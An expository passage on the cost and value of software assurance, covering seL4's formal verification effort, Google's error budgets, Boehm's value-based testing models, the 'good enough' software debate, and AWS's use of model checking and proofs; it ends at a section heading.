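The proof has two steps. The design proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract specification allows, and the code proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. Together they show that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. For example, the original abstract specification let the kernel choose any program that was ready to run. In the executable specification, the kernel chose one from a set of queues, and the C code stored those queues as linked lists in memory.

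The team spent 80 percent of the effort in the design proof on invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every request. In a list where each entry points to its neighbours, for example, one invariant is that if entry A points forward to B, then B points back to A. The team had to show that no code in the kernel breaks this, including code that doesn't handle the list. To limit this work, the team designed the kernel to check each request completely before changing anything, and to run with interrupts switched off except at chosen points.

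Proof engineers mark each gap in an Isabelle proof with the word "sorry". According to the seL4 project's own history, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, and the kernel was faster than others in its family.

### What the proof cost

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took 20.5. Of the proof effort, 9 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, about half a person-year into the specifications, 8 into the design proof and 3 into the code proof. The total of 22.7 person-years comes to $362 a line. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel and its proof would take 8 person-years with the same methods, or $127 a line.

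They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. (The team's 2009 paper had misprinted the figure as $10,000.) At that price, certifying seL4 conventionally would cost about $8.7 million, according to the website of the research group, Trustworthy Systems, compared with about $3.1 million for the kernel and its proof.

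The comparison somewhat favours seL4. The $1,000 rule of thumb includes outside evaluation and certification, while seL4's figure excludes them and assumes about $139,000 per person-year, which a commercial contractor might not match. But seL4 would have cost less than the rule of thumb even if certification had doubled its cost, and its proof covers more than the standard's highest level requires.

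Published totals for seL4 vary because the team kept adding proofs. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists 31.2 person-years, which matches the original 22.7 plus the later work that Klein and colleagues describe. That later work includes 4.1 person-years of security proofs, or $78 a line. One security proof, which shows that a program cannot change data without permission, took only about seven person-months because the team could prove it from the short abstract specification. The earlier proofs then guaranteed that the property also held for the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken ten times as long.

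### Bugs found by testing and by proof

Before the code proof began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code. The code proof found another 144. The design proof had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which corrected errors in the design or algorithms.

Most of the 144 mistakes were simple. Programmers had mistyped something, misread the executable specification or failed to update every place a change affected. For example, one kind of processor returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, and most of the kernel checked for that value, but one place checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

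The nine-to-one ratio does not show that proof is nine times better than testing, because nobody had tested the C code thoroughly and a normal test campaign would have caught many of the 144 bugs. At the rate Holzmann reported for released software, a kernel of this size would still have reached customers with 4 to 44 bugs. Repeating the proof would take about 6 person-years, or $830,000 at the team's rate, which is $19,000 to $190,000 for each of those bugs. That is about a tenth of the range for the 10,000-line program at $1,000 a line.

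Attackers increase the expected loss from each remaining bug. The Shuttle's fatal errors stayed hidden because the emergencies that would trigger them were rare. An attacker looks for the rare input that triggers a bug and supplies it, so a bug that would almost never cause an accident can still be very likely to cause a loss.

### What the proof assumes

Huang and colleagues surveyed more than 30 verified systems in use and declined to call any of them bug-free. seL4 shows why, since its proofs in 2014 assumed that the hardware worked as described, that 600 lines of assembly language were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. The proofs left out about 1,200 lines of startup code and covered only kernels for one family of processors, so anyone running seL4 on an Intel chip at that time was using an unverified version.

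The proof of the C code originally also depended on the compiler being correct. When the team tried CompCert, a verified compiler, the verified kernel at first crashed because the instructions for assembling the finished program relied on how the old compiler behaved. The team later built a tool that compares the machine code with the C code function by function. It found no real compiler errors in seL4, but it worked completely only when the compiler optimized the code less, which typically made the kernel 15 to 25 percent slower.

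A proof's assumptions can fail in practice. On one circuit board, the team often saw interrupts that the proof's hardware model excluded. Klein, Andronick and colleagues add in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the model does not include time, so the proofs do not rule out information leaks through how long an operation takes. They also note that testing relies on assumptions, since a test is useful only if its inputs resemble real ones.

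Proving functional correctness also doesn't show that the specification is right, which was the problem behind the Ariane 5 and 737 MAX failures. The security proofs helped by revealing many ways for information to pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The specification allowed them, so they were not bugs. The team closed some of them by changing the part of the kernel that shares out processor time, and listed the settings that block the others.

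### Keeping the proof up to date

A computer rechecks all the proofs after every change to the kernel and reports which parts have failed, and people then have to repair those parts. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a 1979 objection by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who wrote that the way programs change "sounds the death knell for verification". They argued that a researcher might spend years verifying a program, but only if the program would then stay the same.

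seL4's records show how far they were right. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Another new feature took a day to design and write, and about a week to verify. These are tolerable ratios, but changes that affect the whole kernel are much worse. The team added a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages, which affected less than 5 percent of the code. It broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Per line, that is nearly twice what the original design and code proofs cost.

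The team therefore does not verify every improvement. In 2014 the fastest unverified version of seL4 handled a message in 188 processor cycles, and the fastest verified version took 227. Klein and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to verifying the faster version, only diminishing returns. But a verified kernel needs no patches for implementation bugs, which saves much of the work that ordinary software needs after release.

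Dassault's proofs survived changes easily because most of them only showed that a variable stayed within a range. seL4's invariants describe how the whole kernel fits together, so a change in one place can break proofs everywhere. Proofs that guarantee more usually take more work to maintain.

### Will verified software become as cheap as ordinary software?

Klein and colleagues expected another verified kernel of seL4's size to take 8 person-years, twice the 4 that a standard tool estimated for an ordinary one. They concluded optimistically that if the effort of verification fell by another factor of two, verified software of this size would be competitive "under all circumstances".

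Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, went further in his 2016 blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*. He estimated that verified software cost two to three times as much as ordinary software, and he expected to close that gap within a few years. He based the comparison on Pistachio, an earlier kernel from a similar university setting. Pistachio's cost leaves out the later work of finding and fixing bugs, so he thought the true gap was smaller.

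The size of the gap depends heavily on which figures are compared:

| Ordinary kernel used for comparison | Person-years | seL4 as built (22.7) | A repeat of seL4 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 without its proof | 2.2 | 10 times the cost | 3.6 times |
| The cost-estimating tool's figure | 4 | 5.7 times | 2 times |
| Pistachio | 6 | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |

The top row overstates the cost of proof, because seL4 without its proof still had at least 144 bugs that someone would have had to find. The right-hand column understates it, because nobody had yet built the second kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, which shares several authors with the 2014 paper, puts the gap at about a factor of five, close to the figure for seL4 as built.

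Heiser's main evidence was Cogent, a programming language his group designed for systems software. Its compiler translates a program into C and generates a proof that the C code is correct, so people don't have to write that proof. The team used Cogent to write a file system and verified two of its operations, about 500 lines. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the file system put about twice as much load on the processor as one written by hand in C.

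Heiser warned against reading too much into such small samples, because effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. This weakens his case considerably. If the square rule held exactly, 500 lines of seL4-style code would need only about 0.08 person-years per thousand lines, far less than Cogent's 0.6. The rule is probably unreliable for such small pieces of code, and a line of Cogent does more than a line of C, but the comparison still does not show that Cogent would keep its advantage on a whole kernel.

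There is also evidence for the square rule. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* compared thousands of lemmas, the small theorems that make up a large proof. Within each project, the length of a lemma's proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, and the effort grew in proportion to the length. A wider study found the same pattern in only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, but it was strongest in software verification. If the rule holds for whole programs, a kernel ten times the size of seL4 would need 100 times the proof, or about 1,100 person-years, while the effort of ordinary development would grow only about tenfold. Klein and colleagues report that another project tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which has 105,000 lines according to Huang and colleagues, but gave up and switched to a small idealised version.

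Ten years later, proofs are still far longer than the programs they cover. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker designed to run inside an operating-system kernel, and the proofs about the running program are fourteen times the program's size. Practitioners whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed in 2025 still complained about cost. Heiser's "few years" have passed, and hand-written proof is still not as cheap as ordinary software. His prediction now depends mostly on machines writing the proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tests language models on seL4's theorems, and *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified a small teaching kernel for less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers.

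### Proving a small core and isolating the rest

If the effort of proof rises faster than the size of a program, the obvious way to reduce it is to prove less code. A kernel makes this possible because it controls what every other program can reach. In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory, a device or a channel to another program only if it holds a permission that the kernel keeps for it. The security proofs show that no program can gain permissions beyond those its designers planned, or change data that its permissions do not cover. Engineers can therefore guarantee that unverified programs cannot interfere with the critical ones, even if the unverified programs are hostile.

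Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, recommend this design for million-line systems, in which only a few tens of thousands of lines would need proof. They work for the defence company General Dynamics and for NICTA, so they had an interest in selling the idea, but the arithmetic is persuasive. At $40 a line, an ordinary million-line system costs $40 million. At $400 a line, the top of their range, verifying all of it would cost $400 million, even if the square rule did not apply. Verifying only 30,000 lines would add about $11 million, or 27 percent, to the original cost.

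Reusing the kernel makes proof cheaper still. seL4 and its proofs are free for anyone to use, so the maker of a new product pays only for that product's own critical code. Earlier kernels from the same research had reached more than 2 billion devices by 2014. Spread over that many devices, seL4's original proof would cost less than a fifth of a cent each.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the US defence research agency DARPA tested the design on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA hired professional attackers to break into the original version, and they gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. Its mission computer ran one large program on Linux that communicated with the ground station, operated the camera and sent commands to a separate flight computer, so a successful attack on any part could reach the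 controls.

Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proof, did most of the rebuilding, in four steps:

1. They ran the entire old system, including Linux, inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They divided it into several virtual machines that could communicate only through a few narrow channels.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts, including the code that checks whether an order really comes from the ground station, to run directly on seL4 without Linux. They left the camera software in its virtual machine.
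4. They assessed the security of the whole from the strength of each part and the barriers between them.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around hills in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard while compromised camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attackers had all the code and documents, and the team had given them complete control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not break out of the virtual machine or affect the aircraft's safe operation.

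The flight is good evidence that the barriers work, though a failed attack cannot prove that no attack would succeed. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness. The team rewrote parts of it in a language that prevents common memory errors, but did not prove that those parts worked correctly. The argument connecting the kernel's proofs to the safety of the aircraft was also informal. According to the article, systems like this can now cost less than traditional testing, but that claim comes from the people who built seL4, and whether it holds depends on how much of the product is critical.

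The design worked on the helicopter because the requirement, that only genuine orders reach the flight computer, was narrow enough for a small amount of code to enforce. It would not have helped if the flight computer itself had calculated the wrong thing, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. According to the article, the savings also shrink when a property depends on many trusted components, or on large ones, because each needs its own assurance.

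## Web services that plan for a set amount of failure

The team behind seL4 set out to remove every bug from a small kernel. Large web services, such as search engines and email sites, are poor candidates for this approach because their developers may change the code every day and most users simply try again after a failure. Google runs many such services and decides in advance how often each one may fail. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running, explains the method.

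Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the Google group responsible for this work, concluded that 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for almost any service, according to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Each improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the one before, and it takes engineers away from building new features. Users also stop noticing the improvements. If a user's phone and network work 99 percent of the time, that user will meet about 101 failures in 10,000 attempts when the service itself works 99.99 percent of the time, and about 100 when it works 99.999 percent of the time.

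### The error budget

Google usually measures a service's availability as the share of requests it answers successfully. A target of 99.9 percent lets the service fail one request in 1,000, or be completely down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. This permitted amount of failure is the error budget, and a team can use it up in one long outage or in thousands of scattered errors.

A product manager sets the target, and a monitoring system measures how the service performs. While some of the error budget remains, the developers may release new features. When it runs out, they stop and work on reliability. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an imaginary mobile game. If the game exceeds its budget for the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. Any incident that uses more than 20 percent of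 the budget requires a written investigation. The company's chief technology officer settles disputes.

Google introduced the budget partly to end an argument between its developers and the engineers who keep the service running. It judges developers mainly on how quickly they deliver features, and the engineers on how rarely the service fails. Before the budget, the two groups negotiated over how much testing a release needed, and the better negotiators could win. Now developers who want to skimp on tests know that an outage may delay their own next launch. If the limit holds them back too much, they can ask for a lower reliability target, but someone must then openly accept the extra failures.

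The reliability target is also an upper limit, because a team whose service fails far fewer requests than allowed has probably been too cautious. In 2006, Google set a lower target for YouTube than for its business email and documents, because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more. Business customers could not work during an outage, and their contracts could include penalties if Google missed the target.

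Unlike the makers of an airliner, a web team can check whether it meets its target. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 fails, a service must handle about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure, by the same formula that gives 3 billion hours for the one-in-a-billion rate. A service with 2.5 million requests a day receives that many in under two minutes. Failures tend to come in clusters, so teams measure over weeks, which is still practical.

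### The $900 calculation

To show how it chooses a target, Google takes a service that earns $1 million, with every request worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent saves 0.09 percent of the requests:

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

The improvement is worth making if it costs less than $900. This applies the expected-loss rule to individual requests. If the service earns its $1 million from 100 million requests at one cent each, the improvement prevents 90,000 failures, each of which would lose one cent.

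| Availability | Permitted failure in 30 days | Revenue lost out of $1 million | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | $10,000 | – |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | $100 | $900 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | $10 | $90 |

Each extra nine of reliability is worth a tenth as much as the one before. If it also costs 100 times as much, the ratio of cost to benefit rises 1,000-fold at every step, so adding a nine can be clearly worthwhile at one level and clearly wasteful at the next.

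Revenue matters just as much. Boehm (2004), in *Automating Value-Based Software Engineering (VBSE)*, listed the revenue that companies of the time lost per hour of downtime: $275,000 for Intel, $27,000 for Amazon and $3,000 for eBay. Raising availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent prevents about 7.9 hours of downtime a year, which would have been worth about $2.2 million to Intel, $213,000 to Amazon and $24,000 to eBay.

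The $900 is a rough figure. It is too high if users whose requests fail come back a minute later and spend the same money, and too low if some of them never come back. Google acknowledges that lost trust and damage to its reputation are very hard to measure. For services with no clear link between requests and revenue, it suggests comparing the service's error rate with that of internet providers, which fail between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time. Users can't distinguish errors below that level from the faults of their own connection.

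### Why late repair is cheap

Changes to the software cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. A team could prevent some of these outages by testing every change for longer, as NASA did with the Shuttle's software. Web teams rely more on three techniques that limit the damage a bad change can cause.

Engineers first release a change to a small share of users, a practice called canarying. If errors increase, monitoring raises an alarm, and the team restores the previous version before looking for the bug.

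Suppose a service earns $1 million in 30 days, or about $23 a minute, and a new version has a bug that makes every request fail. A team with monitoring and a way to roll back releases restores the old version in ten minutes. With neither, the team needs four hours to notice the problem and write a fix.

| How the team releases the faulty version | Lost revenue | Share of a 99.9% error budget |
|---|---|---|
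| To everyone, corrected in 4 hours | $5,600 | 556% |
| To everyone, reversed in 10 minutes | $230 | 23% |
| To 1% of users, corrected in 4 hours | $56 | 5.6% |
| To 1% of users, reversed in 10 minutes | $2.30 | 0.2% |

The bug is the same in all four rows. Gradual release reduces the number of users who encounter it, monitoring reduces the time before anyone notices, and reversal lets the team restore the service before finding the cause. A proof or a longer test would have removed the bug, but in the last row that would have saved only $2.30 in revenue, plus the engineers' repair time. High assurance is hard to justify here mainly because limiting the harm from failures this way costs so little.

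Releasing a change to a small share of traffic can miss a rare bug. If 1 percent of 2.5 million daily requests go to the new version, a bug that affects one request in 100,000 will show up about once in four days, and the team may well release the change to everyone before then. The bug will then cause about 25 failures a day out of the 2,500 that a 99.9 percent target permits, which is too few to matter if each does as little harm as the others.

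How easily an update can be undone also depends on who controls the machines. A web service runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can restore the previous version for everyone at once. The A320 recall used the same remedy, but engineers had to visit aircraft all over the world to install it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike left millions of customers' Windows computers unable to start normally, and many needed repair by hand.

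AI coding tools make it harder to stay within an error budget, because they let a team produce more changes. If a team releases twice as many changes and each is as likely to fail as before, the 70 percent of outages that come from changes will double, and total outages will rise by 70 percent. The team then uses up its error budget sooner and has to stop releasing. This protects users from most of the extra failures, but the team gains little from writing code faster unless it also gets better at releasing it safely.

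### How much testing before release

An error budget helps a team that already has a running service, but the developers of a new product have to decide when to stop testing and release it. In *How Much Software Quality Investment Is Enough*, Huang and Boehm (2006) use two models to make this decision. COCOMO II predicts the effort a project will take, and COQUALMO predicts how many defects will remain. Boehm's 2004 talk gives figures for an earlier version of their method.

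The method adds the expected loss from defects to the expected loss from reaching the market late, while competitors win customers. More testing reduces the first loss but increases the second. The method counts extra testing as a cost only through the delay it causes, and does not include testers' pay separately.

Boehm used five levels of assurance and three kinds of company, and measured everything relative to the loss a commercial company would suffer with the least testing. At the nominal level, for example, the commercial company has a 0.24 probability of a loss of size 0.32, which gives an expected loss of 0.077. Adding 0.09 for late release brings the total to 0.17. The last three columns of this table give this total for each level and company.

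| Assurance level | Added test time | Loss from late release | Start-up, total | Commercial firm, total | Financial firm, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0% | 0.008 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 3.01 |
| Low | 12% | 0.027 | **0.12** | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Nominal | 22% | 0.09 | **0.12** | **0.17** | **0.32** |
| High | 34% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Very high | 54% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The start-up, which has the least to lose from defects, does equally well at the low and nominal levels. The commercial and financial firms both do best at nominal. The high level is only slightly worse for the financial firm but far worse for the other two. The companies differ less than one might expect, given that defects cost the financial firm nine times as much as the start-up, because the loss from late release more than triples with each level and soon outweighs everything else.

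With these figures, the high level becomes the best choice only once a company's losses from defects reach nearly four times the commercial firm's, and the very high level only at about 42 times. Losses that large are probably common for safety-critical software and rare for web services. The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because they depend on an assumed penalty for lateness. A company without competitors, or one whose customers will wait, should test more than the table suggests.

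The table's figures also depend on testers looking first for the defects that would cost the most. If testers treat all defects as equally important, the financial firm's best choice moves up to the high level, which involves more testing, and its total loss rises from 0.32 to 0.42. In another of Boehm's examples, tests of a billing system, the most valuable 30 percent of the tests provide 88 percent of the benefit. If all the tests together cost 100 and are worth 100, running only the most valuable 30 percent gives a net gain of 58. A tool that cost 30 and halved the cost of running every test would give a net gain of 20.

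### "Good enough" software and its critics

Consultants had made a similar case in the 1990s with less mathematics. In *When good enough software is best*, Yourdon (1995) complained that customers ask for the best possible cost, schedule, staffing, features and quality at once, which is impossible, and that developers do not choose rationally among them. James Bach, a specialist in software testing, developed the idea further and refined it in *Good Enough Quality* (Bach, 1997).

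InformIT's *Exposing the Fallacy of "Good Enough" Software* summarises Bach's view that software is good enough when its benefits outweigh its problems and further improvement would do more harm than good. The harm is the time and money that the team could have spent on something more useful. The team should therefore judge each defect separately, repair the serious ones and knowingly release the product with the rest. Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas, who wrote a popular book on programming practice, told Venners (2003) in *Good Enough Software* that a project should specify its level of quality as a requirement, like any other feature.

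Supporters can point to what people buy. The essay *[Cheap] Good Practice is Unusually Hard to Create* argues that customers will usually choose a $50 program that occasionally destroys their data over a solid one at many times the price, even if the lost data is worth more than the money they save. The reliable version often never gets made. This is good evidence of what sells but weaker evidence of what is worth having, since the essay concedes that the choice may be irrational.

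Some early advocates of formal methods thought that nobody should build a system that could not be proved correct. Boehm, Port and Sullivan, in *Value Based Software Engineering*, call the assumption behind this view "wildly incorrect", because companies have created enormous value without proofs. They suggest that the advocates were thinking of software that hardly changes. They think formal methods can pay off for products that do hardly change and sell in large numbers, such as the software in a car's steering gear.

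The InformIT article rejects "good enough" as a pseudo-economic argument and urges developers to resist the idea that bugs are inevitable. A stronger reply is that quality costs less than it seems, because removing a bug early is much cheaper than removing it late. eWeek reports that many studies found inspecting code cheaper than testing it, with ratios from 6 to 1 at the defence contractor TRW to 20 to 1 at an IBM laboratory. Managers often object that such old figures come from companies unlike their own, so one firm described by InformIT measured its own repair times and found that fixing a defect after release took 32 hours on average.

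Removing bugs early does not necessarily save time, even when late repairs take many hours, because many bugs never need repair. If, as Holzmann suspected, only about one bug in ten ever causes a complaint, removing a bug early saves an average of 3.2 hours of later work. Wagner gives about an hour for a defect caught in a requirements review and 8 hours for one caught in system testing. The review is therefore worth the time, but the testing is not unless the bugs it finds would do a lot of damage. Few bugs would in a web service that releases changes gradually and can reverse them quickly.

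Removing each defect tends to take more effort as defects get scarcer. The National Academies' *Critical Code* (2010) quotes estimates by Capers Jones, a consultant who collects data on software projects, of the share of development effort that goes to testing. Removing 90 percent of defects takes 39 percent of the effort, removing 96 percent takes 48 percent, and removing 99.9 percent takes 58 percent. If everything other than testing takes 100 person-months, testing takes 64, 92 and 138 person-months at those three levels. For a program with 1,000 defects, going from 90 to 96 percent takes about half a person-month per additional defect removed, and going from 96 to 99.9 percent takes about 1.2.

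Going from 100 remaining defects to one raises the cost of the whole project by 45 percent. Supporters of "good enough" software can point out that the last defects cost more and more to remove, but critics can reply that 45 percent is modest wherever a single defect could be expensive.

Critics also argue that quality saves time. In Benediktsson's model, as Ganssle summarises it, schedules fall by almost half at organisations with a very mature process. If that were generally true, Boehm's penalty for late release would shrink, and companies should do much more early checking than they do. But this result also comes from a cost model of the COCOMO family, the kind Boehm used. Jones (2013), in *Corporate Software Risk Reduction in a Fortune 500 Company*, presents a four-year programme at a large manufacturer as an example for others. That company began the programme after several major software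 failures, so it had more to gain than most.

The lecture slide *Time to Market Wins* accepts that good development and testing practices reduce costs over a product's life, but argues that products no longer have a life in this sense, because each release adds so many features that it is practically a new program. If so, a company may abandon the code before it sees the savings. This is plausible for a new app, but much less so for a service that has run for twenty years.

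### Failures that an error budget does not measure

An error budget counts every failed request equally, regardless of the harm it causes. Google gives the example of an application that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly, but the harm is slight. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it is right to shut down the whole service while engineers investigate.

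Suppose a bug exposes someone's contacts in one request out of a million. A 99.9 percent target permits 1,000 failures in that million, so the leak uses a thousandth of the budget. The monitoring system may even record the request as a success because the server sent a response. Gradual release would limit how many people the bug affected, but returning to the previous version would not undo the leaks that had already happened.

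Very rare, very large losses are just as hard to see. Suppose a service earning $1 million a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of permanently losing its customers' data, and that this would destroy a business worth $20 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, about 22 times what the service would gain from going to 99.99 percent availability. Yet the error budget would probably look healthy until the data was lost. The team could not measure the risk by watching the service, because confirming that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without one. Airliner makers face the same difficulty.

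Google's approach allows a single service to spend more on reliability for some data than for other data. For Google+, its former social network, Google suggested keeping the data that enforced users' privacy in a highly available, consistent database. Data that only made the service more pleasant could go into a cheaper store that was less reliable and sometimes out of date.

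## Amazon's use of proofs in a commercial cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents storage and computing power to other companies. No regulator requires it to prove anything about its software, and its failures usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. Even so, its engineers have used formal methods since 2011, from checking a mathematical model of a design to proving that finished code is correct. AWS uses them mostly to prevent rare, irreversible failures, which an error budget measures poorly.

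Amazon uses proofs mainly because of its scale. By 2013 the storage service S3 held two trillion files and handled 1.1 million requests a second. The engine that decides who may open which file runs a billion times a second. A bug that affected one call in a trillion would occur about 86 times a day, and each time it might expose a private file to a stranger. Reinstalling the previous version would not undo the exposure or recover a file that S3 had lost.

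According to AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale*, S3 is designed for "11 9s" of durability, or about a 1 in 100 billion chance of losing a given file in a year. With two trillion files, that allows about 20 losses a year. In principle, AWS could check this target from its own records. It would need 300 billion file-years without a loss for 95 percent confidence, and two trillion files accumulate that many in two months. But a clean record is weak evidence that the next code change is safe, because a single bug could destroy millions of files at once.

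The methods below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a model of the design (TLA+, P) | No order of events breaks the stated rules, for the system sizes tried | Whether the code follows the design |
| Testing the code against a model | Code and model agreed on every input tried | All other inputs, and errors in the model |
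| Proving the model, then testing the code against it | The model has the stated properties for every input | Whether the code matches the model on untried inputs |
| Proving the code (Dafny, Lean) | The code meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification, compiler and libraries are right |

### Checking the design

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. A model checker tries every possible order of these steps, which include crashes and lost messages, and looks for one that breaks a rule such as "no committed data is ever lost".

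Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, describe the first big success, on the database DynamoDB. Rath, who had designed the mechanism that copies customers' data between data centres, had already tested it with simulated network failures, run it for long periods under load and written proofs by hand. Rath then learned TLA+ and described the design in it within a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten computers, found a sequence of 35 steps that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it.

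The article lists six specifications, between 102 and 939 lines long, that exposed ten bugs, not counting others in proposed fixes and optimisations. Engineers typically needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results. If each specification took three weeks and an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the ten bugs cost less than $9,000 each to find, excluding computing time and later upkeep. Preventing the loss of customers' data is probably worth far more.

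*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning it and writing a specification, and the TLA+ checker found the bug in seconds. When the engineer added the fix the team had already designed and reviewed, the checker found another way to trigger the same bug.

These early users may not have been typical. Amazon's 2025 review, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai), reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS therefore adopted P, a language first published in 2013, in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P in a redesign that made sure customers always see the latest version of a file, and removed several design errors early. Schwiderski-Grosche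 (2023) of AWS counted dozens of projects that had used TLA+.

A checked design does not guarantee correct code. Newcombe and colleagues admit that they do not know whether their code matches the design. Since 2023 a tool called PObserve has narrowed this gap by comparing logs from running systems with the P model. A checker also tests only the rules that engineers give it. In one of the six cases, it missed a bug because engineers had not included a rule that the system must always eventually make progress.

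### Testing the code against a model

In 2021 AWS was gradually introducing ShardStore, a new program of more than 40,000 lines that writes S3's files to disk. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) explain that they did not try to prove it correct because engineers were changing it constantly and proofs of other storage systems had added 3 to 10 times as much code as the system itself. For ShardStore, that would have meant another 130,000 to 440,000 lines.

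Instead they wrote a simple model of each component. For example, the real index is a complex structure spread across the disk, while its model is an ordinary lookup table. A tool generates random sequences of operations, runs them on both the component and its model, and reports any difference. Other tests simulate crashes or vary the order in which the steps of simultaneous tasks run.

The tests caught 16 faults before release, including two in the models. In one case, a background task had written a new piece of the index to disk but had not yet recorded its location. Another task, which was clearing unused space, found no record of the piece and discarded it.

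Two specialists worked on the project for nine months and a third for three. At $250,000 a year each, their work would cost about $440,000, or $31,000 for each of the 14 faults in ShardStore itself. S3 keeps copies of each file on several machines, so a fault that affects one machine after a crash does not lose the file. But machines running the same software share its bugs, as the Shuttle's four primary computers did, so copies protect less well against a bug that affects all the machines.

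The method can miss bugs. One went unnoticed because every test used a cache (a store of recently used data) so large that the code for fetching missing data hardly ever ran. A reviewer found the bug by reading the code. AWS nonetheless told customers that the method gives "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof while adding about 13 percent to the program's code. By the engineers' own figures, the extra code is 20 percent of the size of the program, and 13 percent is its share of all the code, including tests.

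### A proved access-control engine

Brooker and Desai think the large investment in proof can be worthwhile for critical security boundaries, such as the code that controls access. AWS customers write policies that state who may do what with which files, and an engine grants or refuses each request. By 2019 the existing engine was old enough, and so many customers relied on its exact behaviour, that its engineers found it hard to be sure any complex change was safe. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they spent four years replacing it with one written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The work had four stages:

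1. They wrote a specification of what the old engine did. Tests against the old engine exposed 13 differences, which they corrected. They also proved 52 properties of the specification, for example that a refusal in any policy overrides every permission.
2. They wrote a fast engine and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification for every input.
3. They built a compiler to translate the engine into readable Java, so that colleagues who did not know Dafny could review it.
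4. Throughout 2023 they ran the new engine beside the old one on live traffic and compared the answers.

The live comparison exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors in the specification. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine's results occasionally depended on them. The final version matched the old engine on a million billion requests, about 12 days of traffic at the full rate. AWS switched to it in 2024 without incident, and it answers requests three times as fast.

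That comparison is such strong evidence that it raises Holzmann's question of what proof adds to testing. If the requests were a random sample of future traffic, they would show with 95 percent confidence that the engines disagree less than about once in four days. For ordinary traffic on launch day, the proof probably added little. It matters more against attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary traffic does not contain, and for later changes. When engineers add a feature, they can't check it against the old engine, but they can prove that existing policies still work as before.

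The old engine also gave the team a working system to check the specification against, which the engineers of Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX lacked. A new product has no such reference. Even a perfect engine applies only the policies that customers write, which may not grant the access they intended. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, built a tool to analyse how several kinds of policy interact.

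The proofs had about five lines for every line of the engine, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4, but they were fragile. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, sometimes one unrelated to the change, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team fixed much of this by spelling out steps that it had left to the automatic prover. This lengthened the proof for the text-handling code from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of fragile proof steps fell from 41 to 4.

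### Cedar

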